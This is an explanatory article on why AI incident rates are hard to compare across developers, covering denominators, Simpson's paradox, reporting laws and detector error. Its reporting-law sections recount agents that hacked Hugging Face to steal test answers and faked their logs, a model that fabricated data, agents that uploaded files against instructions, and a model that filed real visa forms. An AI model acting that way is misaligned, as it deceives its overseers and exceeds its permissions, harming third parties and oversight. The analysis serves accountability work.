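# Comparing incident rates across AI developers whose systems are used differently

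## What an incident rate is and why raw comparisons mislead

An AI incident rate is the number of incidents involving an AI system over some period, divided by the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Safety statistics in other fields take the same form, such as deaths per thousand operations or crashes per million miles. AI developers, regulators and researchers have begun to publish counts of incidents and, less often, rates, and readers use both to rank companies. But some companies mostly sell chatbots, while others mostly sell software agents that work for hours on a customer's systems. Companies also differ in whether they search hard for problems or wait for complaints. Any of these differences can produce a lower figure, as can a safer system.

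An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted in a way that is unacceptable under a stated definition. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in users, conversations, agent runs, hours or miles (the choice of unit is itself a problem). The crude rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, with no adjustment. A developer's deployment mix is how its use divides among different kinds of users, tasks, products and safeguards. A stratum is a slice of that use in which cases are roughly alike, such as coding agents or chats with minors.

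Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count is close to uninterpretable without an exposure figure. If reported harms double in a year, the count alone can't show whether systems are failing more often, people are reporting more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled.

### A league table and its source

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incident reports by risk, cause and severity, and it also compares developers by their share of incidents. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* page, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10% of the incidents since 2015 attributed to the ten most often named developers. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents.

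The percentages don't account for how much each company's systems are used. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to public figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Growth on that scale could multiply a company's incidents sixfold even if its product stayed equally safe.

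The tracker's incidents (1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page) come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Contributors submit reports, mostly press articles, and editors group reports of the same event into one numbered entry. The database's definition of an incident includes alleged harms and near harms (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*), so near misses are counted together with deaths.

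Many harms never reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it, and pass that record to someone who reports it; then the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably does not. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 of the database's incidents and concluded that they are not a representative set, and that data of this kind typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence. This matters a lot when ranking developers, because a company whose models are used in banks' back offices is likely to have few entries almost regardless of what its models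 do.

The counts also depend on the work of a few people. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, against 156 from all anonymous contributors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. They include a cluster from Kosovo that grew out of Atherton's decision to work backwards through local coverage of election deepfakes. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occurred in a country or involved a particular company.

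Even a complete catalogue would be hard to turn into a ranking, because entries represent different amounts of harm. Paeth and colleagues call this problem multiplicity. One widely used system can fail thousands of people in the same way, and editors have to decide whether to record one entry or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The two matching entries for 2024 represented two cases, while the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because a couple of them described whole populations of conversations.

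The entries also differ greatly from one another. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged part in planning a mass shooting, Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a voice that resembled hers, a lawyer's false court citations, and the distress of Kenyan workers who labelled graphic text. Weighting them by severity is difficult because people do not agree well on severity. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

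Then there is the matter of whom to blame. "When scams circulate on platforms like Facebook or Instagram, Meta gets implicated," Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, while the tool that made the scam often goes unreported. Rankings from this one database have had different leaders depending on which role the compiler counted:

- Surfshark's *A third of all AI incidents since 2010 linked to 5 companies* (2023) counted a company if it had either developed the system or deployed it (run it in the world). Facebook led with 48 incidents, ahead of Tesla with 40 and OpenAI with 39.
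- *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted deployers only, from data of May 2024. Tesla led with 39, Facebook had 36, and OpenAI had 20.
- The MIT page counted developers, and OpenAI led.

OpenAI's count fell by about half between the Surfshark ranking and the deployer ranking, although the database had grown in between. Presumably many of OpenAI's entries concern products that other firms built on its models.

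The Incident Database's founders wanted engineers to learn from past failures. A catalogue of vivid cases can help with that and can show that a kind of harm exists, but it gives almost no information about which developer is safer.

### Two invented developers

Better data would remove many of these faults, but the one that matters most here would remain even if the data were perfect. In an invented example, developers A and B each handle 100 million sessions over the same period, use the same definition of an incident, and find every incident. Some sessions are chats. The others are agent sessions, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job on its own and can therefore do more damage.

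| | Chats | Incidents in chats | Agent sessions | Incidents in agent sessions | All incidents | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 million | 180 (2 per million) | 10 million | 400 (40 per million) | 580 | 5.8 per million |
| B | 20 million | 20 (1 per million) | 80 million | 2,400 (30 per million) | 2,420 | 24.2 per million |

B's chats go wrong half as often as A's, and B's agents go wrong a quarter less often, so a customer who wanted either a chatbot or an agent would do better with B. Yet B looks about four times worse than A on the crude rate.

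Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. There is nothing mysterious in the arithmetic. A crude rate is an average of the stratum rates, with each stratum weighted by its share of use:

A: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8

B: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.2

Agent work accounts for 24.0 of B's figure of 24.2. An agent session is 20 times as likely as a chat to produce an incident at A, and 30 times as likely at B. By comparison, A's rate is only twice B's in chats and a third higher in agent sessions. The crude rate therefore depends far more on the kind of work than on the developer, and B does much more agent work than A.

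The reversal can occur only if rates differ between strata and the developers have different mixes. If A and B had the same mix, whatever it was, B's crude rate would be lower because its rate is lower in each stratum. If A's mix stayed as it is, B's crude rate would drop below A's only if agent work made up less than about 17% of B's sessions, compared with 80% now.

Medical researchers know the pattern well. The paper *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have a higher mortality* describes Simpson's paradox as an extreme form of confounding. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something left out of a comparison differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. One classic example is kidney stone surgery, where analysts pooled patients with severe and mild disease and drew the wrong conclusion about the surgery.

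One company's figures over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose A improved until its rates matched B's, 1 per million in chats and 30 per million in agent sessions, while its agent share rose from 10% to 30% over a year. Its crude rate would rise by two thirds, from 5.8 to 9.7 per million, even though both its chats and its agent sessions had become safer.

### Why two published rates differ

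When two developers publish different rates, the gap can have four sources, and usually several are at work at once.

Incident rates may differ because the systems differ. One model may be more reliable, or one company may have better filters around its model. Most readers assume the rates reflect this kind of difference.

The mix may differ, as it does between A and B.

Developers may differ in which incidents they detect and which they disclose. Suppose the invented figures are the true rates, but A detects only half of its agent incidents while B detects all of them. A would publish 20 per million for agent work against B's 30 and would seem safer, although its true rate is 40. Companies that detect the same events can also disclose different ones, if one publishes near misses and the other only confirmed harm. Splitting the figures into strata corrects neither problem.

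Chance may account for some of the gap. B's chats produced 20 incidents, but in another period under the same conditions the count might easily be 15 or 25, which would change the rate by a quarter. B's count of 2,400 agent incidents would vary by only a few per cent.

A raw count such as the MIT tracker's contains one further ingredient, the sheer amount of use, which a rate at least divides out.

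Hospital statisticians identified much the same problems after years of published death rates. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* records the complaint that hospital rankings took too little account of case mix (how ill each hospital's patients were to begin with) and failed to separate chance from real causes. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* adds differences in definitions and data quality. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* explains why case mix matters: a unit whose patients have poor prognoses should expect a high rate of poor outcomes, however good its doctors are.

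### Three questions behind one number

Whether the mix of uses distorts a comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer choosing between two models for one job needs to know how safe each model is at that job. The stratum rates come closest to measuring this, though they also reflect each company's filters and customers. Crude rates are useless for this choice, and in the example they would lead the buyer to the wrong developer.

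A regulator judging a company may instead care about the whole service, including the model, the filters, the age checks, the monitoring, and the decisions about who may use the product and for what. Adjusting for the mix of uses then becomes contentious. Suppose A keeps its agent business small because it thinks agents go wrong too often. That restraint is arguably part of what makes A's service safe, and the adjustment would remove the credit for it. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance* warns of the opposite problem, that inadequate adjustment may unfairly target hospitals that admit high-risk patients. A developer whose agents do difficult and valuable work could make the same complaint, but its case is weaker because a developer decides which products to sell, while a hospital often cannot choose its patients. It seems fair to hold a developer accountable for that decision,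 but separately from how well it does the work it has taken on.

Adjustment would hinder someone who wants to know how much harm a company's systems do in total. B's service produced 2,420 incidents and A's produced 580. B's customers ask for riskier work, but that doesn't reduce the harm to the people affected by the extra 1,840 incidents.

Total harm and the rate of harm can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That number grew by two thirds, while its share of the conversations fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough. They extend OpenAI's own data to every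 chatbot, and in the researchers' simulation the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell was only 59%.

Crude rates are appropriate for questions of this last kind. If B expects to double its sessions next year with the same mix and safeguards, its crude rate of 24.2 per million gives a forecast of 4,840 incidents, and B can staff its response team accordingly. A regulator with few inspectors could also reasonably inspect B first, starting with its agents, even while advising a customer to buy from B.

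## Deciding what counts as an incident and what to divide by

Comparing incident rates requires deciding which events to count and what measure of use to divide them by. The AI field has not agreed on either. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Lawmakers and companies have since written several definitions, and an event that counts under one may not count under another.

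### Five sets of reporting rules

California and New York have each passed a law on "frontier" developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

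The European Union's AI Act sets one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. In April 2026, Santoro expected the Act's incident reporting provisions to take effect that August. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet their duty. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing cases of misalignment (models acting against the intentions of their developer or user).

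The table below follows the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York, it follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) and the definitions in the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For the EU, it follows Article 73 of the AI Act and the safety chapter of the code. For OpenAI, it follows Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026).

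| Rules | Scope | Severity threshold | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 |
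| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
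| EU code of practice | Signatories' general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's own models, including in training and testing | None fixed; OpenAI leans towards disclosure when significance is uncertain | 6 business days if ready; 12 after a minor investigation; longer for complex cases | The public | An account of each incident, which security or legal duties may delay |

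The California and New York definitions of a "critical safety incident" match almost word for word. Both cover four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
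- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply inside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

California's legislators chose to make the list this narrow. According to a State Assembly analysis of the bill, one of the amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

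### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In June and July 2026, AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw, reached the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

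At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is hard to dispute for most of the law's definition, since nobody has reported an injury or damage near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the clause on deception applied. Agents that falsify their logs deceive the developer monitoring them, and the exemption covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test seems to have been designed to elicit hacking, not concealment from OpenAI. A stricter official might have demanded a report, but would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

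The event probably wouldn't have qualified under New York's law either, had that law been in force. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that qualify.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, records that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The most likely reason is that the EU code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum death toll or dollar loss. But the code has gaps too. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this doesn't fit cleanly into the code's categories for security breaches or serious harms. SB 53 didn't cover it.

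In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, it disclosed six more incidents along with its own framework. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and made up earnings data when it couldn't retrieve the real figures. In another, agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it. As Fried and Sabin describe them, none of the six injured anyone or did large-scale damage. OpenAI could therefore count six or more incidents under its own framework and none under California's law, for the same months and the same model behavior.

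### One event or many

Two developers could adopt the same definition of an incident and still count differently. One of OpenAI's six incidents consisted of 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written jailbreak-like instructions to itself, including to ignore developer messages. Another combined uploads from October and January. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. A developer could count those applications as one incident or 20, and the Hugging Face breach as one or 700.

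Editors of the AI Incident Database have to decide whether related events are one incident or several, and this multiplicity problem matters more for rates than for catalogues. It makes sense for engineers fixing a fault to group events by cause. For a rate, it is usually better to count each harmful action, because each action belongs to a particular conversation or run in the denominator. Otherwise, a company that groups by cause could report 1 incident where another company would report 20.

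Comparing rates also requires a rule for dating incidents. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so the tip falls in the third quarter by date of occurrence and in the fourth by date of notification. The date of occurrence is the better basis for a rate because the denominator covers use in the same period, but a developer then has to revise its past figures when it finds old incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline, by contrast, runs from discovery, so a company that takes months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

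### Near misses and internal use

GovAI mainly criticizes the state and EU rules for leaving out too much of what happens before anyone gets hurt. Its brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also recommends independent investigation of serious cases, more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action, and rules on what data developers must keep. Attribution matters for comparisons because a victim who can't identify an agent's developer can't add the incident to that developer's count.

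The criticism about internal use needs qualifying for California's SB 53, which doesn't exclude internal use as such. The law's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. Most internal incidents still don't count, because the law requires death or injury and exempts evaluations.

US federal guidance from October 2026 comes closer to what GovAI wants, though developers may ignore it. According to Hoefer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. Actions that an attacker directs, such as through instructions planted in a web page the agent reads,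 don't count as the primary cause. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under these definitions, the visa applications look like a control incident, and the Hugging Face breach almost certainly would be one.

For comparing developers, a definition based on what the model did has a large advantage over one based on catastrophic harm, because it yields enough events to compare. Under SB 53, every developer might report zero incidents for years, which wouldn't show whether a company had been careful or lucky. The disadvantage is that companies have more discretion over what to report. Deciding whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable takes more judgment than checking whether someone died, and one company may report a near miss where another sees an ordinary failed test. Wei and Heim add that reporting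 systems designed for learning rarely also work well for holding companies to account, since the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. A published ranking could deter them in a similar way.

It seems best to publish confirmed harms and near misses in separate columns, so that readers can see whether a developer's high total comes from harms or from reporting near misses openly.

The state laws won't supply those columns. Both exempt incident reports from public records requests and provide only for anonymised yearly totals. California's first report, due from January 2027, may include the number of critical safety incidents the state has reviewed, but nobody will be able to use it to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Counts for named companies will have to come from voluntary disclosure, the press or the courts, none of which reliably includes a measure of use.

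### Six units of exposure

What we divide by can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on which events were incidents. In an invented example, developers C and D sell agents that handle customers' email and files. In one month, each has 100 incidents in which an agent sends or deletes something without permission. C's customers mostly assign three-minute tasks, while D's assign hour-long ones.

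| Unit | C's exposure | D's exposure | C's incidents per million units | D's incidents per million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1 million | 10 | 100 |
| Agent runs | 20 million | 5 million | 5 | 20 |
| Hours of autonomous work | 1 million | 5 million | 100 | 20 |
| Consequential actions | 40 million | 100 million | 2.5 | 1 |

C looks ten times safer than D per user and four times safer per run, but D looks five times safer than C per hour and two and a half times safer per consequential action.

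Dividing by the number of **users** favours products that many people use occasionally, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with an agent all day. It suits harms that build up in a person over time, such as unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and it suits a public health official who wants to know what share of people a problem affects.

Dividing incidents by conversations favours products whose users start a new conversation for each question, because the same amount of use then counts as more conversations. The unit suits harms that develop over several messages, such as when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request at first but gives in after an hour of pleading.

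**Messages.** The message is a natural unit for harms that a single answer can cause, for instance by stating a wrong drug dose. But dividing by messages favours products with a lot of small talk, because every "thanks" enlarges the denominator without adding risk.

Dividing incidents by **agent runs** suits a customer who wants to know how often a job goes wrong. This rate favours developers whose customers ask for short jobs, as C's do. It also depends on how the developer counts runs, since when one agent splits a job among 50 helpers, the developer could record one run or 51.

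Dividing incidents by **hours of autonomous work** corrects for the length of the job, much as dividing by miles does for self-driving cars. Counting hours also helps a company decide how many people it needs to watch its agents. But this measure makes slow systems look safer. If D's agents did the same work with the same mistakes at twice the speed, D's hours would halve and its incident rate would double, from 20 to 40 per million hours.

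**Consequential actions** are steps that change something outside the agent's own workspace and are hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or submitting a form. Most agent accidents happen at these steps, so they are probably the best general unit for comparing agents. However, someone has to decide which steps count, and a developer that included every write to a temporary folder would lower its rate without making anything safer. The unit also misses harm that an agent does by failing to act.

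### The same distress per user and per message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress or of attachment to the product. It gave each figure as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
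| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. A newspaper could fairly report the same estimates as more than half a million people a week showing signs of psychosis or mania, or as one message in 10,000 showing them.

The two columns have a simple relation. If *p* is the share of users who show a sign, *k* the average number of messages showing it that each of them sends in a week, and *m* the average number of messages from all users, then:

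share of messages = *p* × *k* / *m*

For psychosis and mania, *k*/*m* is 0.01/0.07, or one seventh. People who showed the signs did so, on average, in about a seventh as many messages as the average user sends in a week. The published figures are so rounded that the true ratio could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter. If a rival company had the same share of users in crisis, but its users sent twice as many messages in total because they asked more about things like recipes and homework, it would publish 0.005% where OpenAI published 0.01%, and its problem would look half as large.

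Even the order of the categories depends on the unit. Suicidal planning and emotional attachment are equally common when counted by users, but when counted by messages, suicidal signs are two thirds more common than emotional attachment. This is partly because OpenAI's user figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. If both figures used the narrower definition, the message figure would be lower and the gap between the two units wider.

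These numbers measure how often people in distress talked to ChatGPT, whatever ChatGPT replied, so they are not incident rates. The 0.15% includes people who typed that they wanted to die and received a good answer. The figures are more useful as a denominator, because they estimate how many times a bad answer could have done this kind of damage. Mengesha and colleagues used them this way to estimate what share of such conversations went badly.

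### Three denominators for medical AI

Santoro works through the same choice for AI systems in hospitals, and proposes three candidates.

The smallest unit is the model inference, which is any single output the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of inferences, mostly in the background, and current health records can't be used to trace which of them contributed to a bad outcome.

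A coarser unit is the AI-assisted clinical decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This unit counts the moments when AI shapes care. Most electronic records don't flag such decisions, but better logging could make them identifiable.

The coarsest denominator is the number of patient encounters in which any AI system was active. Hospitals could estimate it from existing data, but it counts a visit in which AI drove the diagnosis the same as one in which AI did something trivial.

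In an invented example, 10 patients are harmed in 10,000 hospital stays, and each stay involves 200 outputs and four AI-assisted decisions. Depending on the denominator, the rate is one harm per 1,000 stays, per 4,000 decisions, or per 200,000 outputs. A vendor would presumably prefer to advertise the rate per output because it is the lowest.

Santoro argues that each denominator also implies a theory of who is responsible. The paper doesn't spell these theories out, but counting by inference seems to focus on the model, counting by decision to bring in the clinician who accepted or overruled its advice, and counting by encounter to make the hospital responsible. Santoro doesn't choose one denominator, because none captures every level at which AI affects care. Even an accurate rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision wouldn't show whether AI caused them, since some patients would have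 done badly anyway. Establishing causation requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

### An index of incidents against an index of usage

Car safety is often measured in deaths per vehicle-mile. In July 2026, a group of insurers and AI researchers tried to build a similar measure for AI from public data, to find out whether frontier AI was becoming more reliable per unit of use (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). They did not attempt an absolute rate because the available data measure such different things. They instead built two indices by setting each data series to 1 at its 2023 value, where available, and averaging the series.

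The incident index has four ingredients:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures of content notices, moderation actions, and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which plaintiffs filed 173 from 2023 to 2025

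The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and business spending on access to models. Spending is weighted double to offset the consumer figures.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its starting level. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio with one or two data series removed at a time. With one series removed, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its starting level. Across all 45 variations, the ratio fell in 44. It rose sharply in the one that left only the two companies' own disclosures in the incident index, and Trout and colleagues attribute that rise largely to missing data for 2023.

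Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Three yearly points are too few to formally establish a trend. The incident index doesn't separate actual harm from near misses, harm that a company prevented, or allegations in court. A company that invests in detection finds more violations, so its figures can rise as it gets more careful. Interest in AI produces more press reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the larger effect, in which case some of the fall in the ratio isn't real. Reasoning models inflate the token count, which measures usage, by using many more tokens for small gains, and Google inflates it by running AI on every search. The report is mainly about business agents, but most of the usage data come from consumers.

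Removing one series at a time is a good test of whether a single odd source drives the result, but it can't detect a fault that many of the series share. The size of the fall also depends heavily on which series are paired. When Trout and colleagues divided database incidents by business spending, which grew 25-fold, the ratio dropped to 8.7% of its 2023 value. The only pairing that takes both series from one company divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by ChatGPT messages. Between 2024 and 2025, the actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 value. That is a much smaller improvement, though it covers one year instead of two.

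A deeper problem is that many of the incidents could not have arisen from the use they are divided by. The lawsuits include copyright claims over training data, and the number of those has little to do with how many messages people send. Business spending can grow 25-fold without giving teenagers any more opportunity to become attached to a chatbot. The finding that use has grown faster than recorded incidents is probably right for the industry as a whole, but the same data couldn't be used to rank developers. Gemini's user figures are monthly and ChatGPT's are weekly, which alone would prevent a ranking.

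### A rule for choosing the unit

The denominator should count opportunities for the harm in the numerator. If the harm is a chatbot encouraging suicide, the unit is a conversation in which the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts. If the harm is an agent deleting files without permission, the unit is an action, or at least a run, in which the agent could delete files. For dependence, the unit is a person followed over several months. One company may therefore need several denominators, because a single rate of "incidents per million users" for everything it does will use the wrong unit for most harms.

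One check on a unit is whether doubling its number, with everything else unchanged, would roughly double the expected incidents. ChatGPT's weekly users fail this check for the Hugging Face breach, which happened inside OpenAI's own testing and involved no customers. Dividing the breach by users would make OpenAI look safer than a smaller company with an identical accident, just because ChatGPT is popular. Test runs in which agents had the tools to attempt an escape would be a fair unit, but outsiders usually don't know how many there were. Another check is whether a developer could raise the number of units without changing the risk, by splitting runs or slowing its agents down.

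A narrow unit, such as opportunities for deletion, can hide the effect of a precaution. Suppose a developer removes the power to delete from most of its agents. Its deletions will fall, but so will its opportunities for deletion, so the rate per opportunity may not change. That rate measures only the behavior of the agents that can still delete. Judging the whole service also requires looking at deletions per job, which would fall.

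Often the right unit won't be available. An analyst can then divide by two or three rough substitutes that are biased in different directions, such as runs and hours. If the developers keep the same order each time, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If the order changes, as it does for C and D, the analyst should publish all the rates and not rank the developers.

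## Allowing for unequal detection and disclosure

Two developers may agree on what an incident is and on what to divide by, but they can publish only the incidents that they find and choose to disclose. A published count therefore has several ingredients:

published incidents = (true incidents × detection sensitivity × share disclosed) + false alarms

Detection sensitivity is the share of true incidents that a developer's monitoring or reporting finds. A false alarm is a harmless case that the developer counts by mistake.

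The agents of the invented developers A and B truly cause 40 and 30 incidents per million sessions. If A finds 45% of its incidents and B finds 90%, and both publish everything they find with no false alarms, A publishes a rate of 40 × 0.45 = 18 per million and B publishes 30 × 0.9 = 27. B's true rate is 25% lower than A's, but its published rate is 50% higher. If B published only two-thirds of the incidents it found, its published rate would drop to 18 and the two developers' agents would look equally safe.

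Sensitivity depends on both coverage, the share of sessions a monitor checks, and recognition, the share of incidents in those sessions that it detects. A's sensitivity could therefore be low even if its detector is good. For example, A could use the same software as B, which detects 90% of the incidents in the sessions it checks, but run it on only half of its sessions.

An analyst who knows both sensitivities can recover the true rates per million by dividing each reported rate by its sensitivity, which gives 18/0.45 = 40 for A and 27/0.9 = 30 for B. Ranking the two takes less information, because A's true rate is higher whenever A's sensitivity is less than two thirds (18/27) of B's. But rough estimates of sensitivity may not be enough even to rank them. If A's sensitivity is between 30% and 60%, its true rate is between 30 and 60 per million. If B's is between 80% and 95%, its true rate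 is between 28 and 34. A's true rate is probably higher, but the ranges overlap.

### False alarms and the correction formula

A detector's specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Its false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The rate at which the detector flags sessions is then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

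Solving for the true rate gives the correction for an imperfect detector:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It fails when sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, because the detector then flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate.

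Suppose B's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million agent sessions, it finds 27 of the 30 incidents but also flags 0.1% of the other 999,970 sessions, or about 1,000 harmless ones. B's total is then 1,027 flags per million sessions, and A's, with the same false-positive rate, is 1,018. The two developers look almost identical because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

The formula recovers B's true rate of 30 from the 1,027 flags only if B knows its false-positive rate almost exactly. The table shows what happens if B assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and is slightly wrong.

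| Actual false-positive rate | Flags per million sessions | "Corrected" rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 927 | −81 |
| 0.10% | 1,027 | 30 |
| 0.11% | 1,127 | 141 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate from 30 incidents per million sessions to 141, or to a negative number. For events this rare, correcting the count arithmetically can't replace checking the flags. Developer B would have about 82,000 flags to check across its 80 million agent sessions, and about 2,160 of them would be real.

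Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did a check of this kind in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting had switched off both the bioweapon filters and the logging on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers, affecting about 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts (stored records of one conversation or agent run) as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A company that published raw flags would have reported about nine per million exchanges, nearly all from its own teams or from red-teaming.

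Before the scan, Anthropic's count of misuse on these platforms was zero because nobody was looking for it. The count was still zero after the scan, which was much stronger evidence that there was little or no misuse.

### Measuring what a detector misses

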